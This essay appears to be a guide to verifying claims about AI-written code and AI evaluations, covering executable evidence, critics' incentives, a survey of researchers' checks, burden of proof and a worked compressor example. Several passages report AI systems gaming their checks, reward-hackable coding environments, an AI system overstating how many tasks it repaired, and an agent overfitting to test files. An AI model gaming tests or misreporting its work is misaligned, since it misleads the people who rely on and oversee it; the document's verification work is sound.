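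A good remedy is to require evidence that somebody can run. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), judges from two families of models had to support each verdict of "incorrect" with a script that demonstrates the error. The researchers ran each script on the suspect patch and on a patch known to be correct. Both families judged 172 patches incorrect, but no executed script confirmed the error, and the researchers left these patches undecided.

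This method needs a known correct patch. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) describes an attempt to close loopholes in programming tasks with AI-written tests. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on a patch known to be correct. In one configuration, the system claimed to have repaired five tasks, but running the tests confirmed only two. Part of that shortfall came from the experiment itself, because the researchers had regenerated the cheating programs the tests were meant to catch.

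### Staff, experts and strangers

A company's own staff can find faults that outsiders can't, because they have the failed runs and the unreleased code. They may also choose flattering comparisons without reporting any false number. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi praises Google for publishing a 217-page safety report but complains that it compares the new model with Gemini 3.8 Flash in some places and Gemini 3.1 Pro in others, selected so that the new model always wins. A reader can guard against this by asking for every older model's results on every measure.

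An outside expert has less reason to do this, though that depends on who pays the expert. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* reports tests by the startup Gray Swan, which found that models gamed their checks at rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control. It has also developed 12 other tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Readers should know about that connection, although Nvidia's models were among the worst, so there is no sign of favouritism.

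Rivals have the expertise and a motive to find faults. OpenAI reported in August 2025 that it and Anthropic had each run its internal safety tests on the other's public models. But rivals also share some interests, since both companies would suffer if the public lost trust in AI.

A hostile stranger has no such reason to hold back. main_horse found a fault in Sakana's program that the company's own checks had missed. But hostile critics can also overstate their findings, as nindalf did in calling Cursor's browser a version of Servo. A stranger who wants to find a failure may also stop looking after finding one. A hostile verdict, like an accusation of cheating, therefore needs evidence that others can reproduce. If a capable critic searches hard and finds nothing, that is some of the best evidence a claimant can get.

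No single verdict is final, because qualified people also disagree, as the maintainers in METR's study did about patches their projects had already merged.

### What researchers say they do

Most people who use AI-written code don't consult any of these outsiders. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (September 2026), O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty analysed 506 accounts by researchers who write code. Each account described one recent task and how the researcher decided the AI's output was acceptable. Many mentioned more than one check.

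| Check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Compared it with an independent benchmark | 7.5% |
| Used automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person | 2.0% |
| Asked a second AI | 0.4% |

Running the code is enough to find a crash, but not a miscalculated average. Of the 88 researchers who had used AI for debugging, 31 mentioned no other check.

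The researchers also rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were in their ability to evaluate the output. These ratings were not reliably related to the checks they reported, and were more closely related to their confidence in the AI tool (a correlation of 0.33) and in doing the task without it (0.30). So even when a scientist is sure that AI-written code is right, others should still ask how they checked it.

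The survey can't show that the other 92.5% of the results were wrong or even unchecked. People reported only what they thought worth mentioning, and many tasks were small. Someone who asks for thicker lines on a graph can check the result by looking at it. The accounts also date from the summer of 2025 and mostly involve ChatGPT, so they describe short requests more than long projects by agents. One respondent made two small data files with an obvious answer and ran the code on them, which is a good check that anyone could copy.

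### Why the burden falls on the claimant

If users seldom check thoroughly, somebody else has to, and there is a strong argument that it should be the person making the claim:

1. People who announce a result want others to believe it or act on it.
2. With AI, an impressive claim takes little effort to produce but may take hours to check.
3. The claimant already has the logs, the failed runs and the exact version, while an outsider may be unable to obtain them at any price.
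4. The claimant should therefore supply the evidence before expecting belief.

The second premise is newer than the others. Luu writes in *The benchmarkpocalypse* that someone can spend seconds generating something that takes other people minutes to hours to understand. Luu used to examine most performance claims in some detail, but there are now too many. Luu found AI systems' analyses of such claims useful but often quite wrong, so they haven't solved this problem.

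The claimant's effort also saves other people's time. If a company spends an hour writing build instructions that 50 readers would each have needed an hour to work out, it saves 49 hours overall.

Luu assumes that such claims are "false in spirit (even if technically correct)" unless there is reason to believe them. Luu admits that this assumption will sometimes be wrong, and gives the example of pgrust, a project that attracts many sceptical comments. Luu hasn't examined it in detail but trusts its benchmarks because Michael Malis started it. Without knowing Malis, Luu would have taken it for another low-quality AI rewrite. Anyone who makes the same assumption would dismiss equally good work by an unknown programmer.

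A reader who disbelieved every such claim would also have dismissed Cursor's browser, which did open web pages, and Sakana's system, which did speed up some programs. The argument above shows that a reader may withhold belief until there is evidence, not that the claim is false. People who call an unexamined result fake are making a claim that needs evidence too.

Whether an unsupported claim is worth checking depends on what the reader could gain. Suppose only one in ten such claims is true, and checking one takes two hours. A reader who would save 40 hours if the tool works gains four hours on average for every two spent checking. If the tool would save only five hours, the average gain is half an hour, and it makes sense to ignore the claim.

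### Reasons for withholding material

Claimants sometimes have good reasons not to publish everything. A hospital can't release patients' records, and someone who has found a security hole should give the developers time to fix it. Publishing held-out test data allows later AI systems to train on it. Companies also have trade secrets, which is why, according to thezvi, Google's report is vague about how its safeguards work.

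A good reason for secrecy excuses the claimant from publishing, but it doesn't make the claim any better supported. The claimant can still do several things:

- An outside expert can examine the material under a confidentiality agreement and publish a verdict.
- Critics can choose new inputs, and the claimant can return the outputs without revealing the program. This works well when the answers are easy to check.
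- The claimant can publish a *cryptographic hash*, a short code calculated from a file that in practice changes whenever the file does. When the file comes out later, anyone can confirm that it is the same one. The hash doesn't show that the file is any good.

### What a claimant should publish

For a program or an experiment, the evidence should include:

- a fixed version of the code, with the inputs that produced each published picture or number
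- build steps that somebody has tried on a clean computer, available from the first day and not, as with Cursor's browser, several days later
- all the tests, including the ones that fail
- the baselines, with their versions, settings and machines, and the individual results behind any average
- the record of human intervention described earlier, including the number of runs and the unedited trace logs.

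Publishing the list of failing tests saves critics from rediscovering known faults and shows users what to avoid. It also makes the passing results more credible, because readers can see that the tests can fail.

A hobbyist who shares a weekend experiment owes much less than a company that wants customers to replace a working product. Anyone who can't supply an item can make a smaller claim instead. For instance, a company without a record of interventions should leave out "autonomously", but it can still write that agents produced most of the code if the commit history supports this.

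### From the cheapest check to the dearest

A checker can usually work through the following steps in order. The times are rough guesses for a medium-sized program.

| Step | Time | What may be accepted if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the exact claim and compare it with known limits, such as a chip's peak speed | 10 minutes | Nothing yet |
| 2. Check any certificate, or a formal proof and its statement | Minutes to days | This particular answer or theorem is correct |
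| 3. Build the fixed version on a clean computer and run an example | 30 minutes | It runs |
| 4. Try ordinary, extreme and forbidden inputs, and compare with a trusted program | 2 hours | It does the job for the kinds of input tried |
| 5. Measure it against a strong baseline on a holdout | Half a day | It is better than the baseline at that kind of work |
| 6. Trace it, and remove the part that supposedly matters | A day | It works by the stated means |
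| 7. Read the logs and search for earlier work | Several days | The stated maker made it, and it is probably new |
| 8. Repeat the result with independent code or data, or compare it with other approaches | Weeks | It supports a general conclusion |

For creative work, blinded judges replace the measurements in step 5. Checks of a research finding normally have to go as far as step 8, because the earlier steps examine the code more than the conclusion.

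Quick checks come first because they can make the slow ones unnecessary. Suppose a five-minute check has a 20% chance of refuting a claim, and a two-hour check has a 50% chance. Doing the short check first takes 5 + 0.8 × 120 = 101 minutes on average. Doing the long one first takes 120 + 0.5 × 5 = 122.5 minutes. In general, the best next check is the one with the highest chance of refutation per minute. A checker who suspects a hidden library should therefore look for it before measuring speed.

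The checker can stop once the evidence is good enough for the decision at hand. If the program changes later, the earlier results apply only to the old version.

### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a company announces, "Our agents built a file compressor from scratch in a weekend with no human help. It is three times as fast as gzip and makes smaller files." The company and all the results below are invented, but gzip is a real and widely used compression program.

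The tester first examines the claim's wording. gzip has settings from 1, the fastest, to 9, which makes the smallest files. If the company compared its speed with setting 9 and its file sizes with setting 1, both halves of the claim would be true even if the new program didn't beat gzip on both speed and size at any one setting. So the tester decides to use gzip's default setting and measure speed and size in the same run.

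There is no certificate for the whole program. But each compressed file can be checked by restoring it and comparing the result with the original.

The company has published a fixed version with build steps. It builds on a clean computer in four minutes and compresses a text file, so the tester accepts that it runs.

Next, the tester compresses 1,000 files drawn at random from an archive, copies only the compressed versions to a second computer, and restores them there. The second computer is necessary because a program that had secretly kept the originals would pass on the first. All 1,000 files come back identical. By the rule of three, the failure rate for files like these is probably below 0.3%. However, the program crashes on an empty file. The company fixes this the next day, and the tester repeats the experiment with 1,000 new files because the program has changed. It passes again.

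On the company's own 12 test files, the new program is 3.1 times as fast as gzip and its output is 15% smaller. But it uses eight processor cores, while gzip uses one. The tester switches to pigz, a version of gzip that can use several cores, and the new program is then only 1.2 times as fast. On the tester's own files, which the company has never seen, it is still 1.2 times as fast, but its output is 2% larger. The tester accepts that the program is slightly faster but rejects the claim that its output is smaller.

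The difference comes from a list of common phrases that the program replaces with short codes. This is a respectable technique, but most of the phrases come from the company's 12 files. When the tester deletes the list, the size advantage on those files disappears, and the results on the tester's files hardly change. The program uses no outside libraries and works without a network connection, so "from scratch" is true in the sense that it has no borrowed parts.

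The company sends its logs on request. They show that the agents wrote all the code, but an engineer chose the test files, told the agents on Sunday to use all eight cores, and picked the best of four runs. The claim of "no human help" is therefore false. The logs also show an agent adding the phrases after it saw its score on the 12 files. Nobody had told it not to, so the tester calls this overfitting and doesn't accuse anyone of cheating.

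One program chosen from four runs is poor evidence that agents can replace compression specialists. The company didn't claim that they can, but some readers may conclude it from the announcement. Testing it would require giving agents and specialists the same task, budget and holdout.

Someone who only wanted a compressor for backups could have stopped after the speed test and would probably stay with pigz. A 1.2-times speedup with slightly larger files is hardly worth the risk of trusting backups to software that almost nobody has used.
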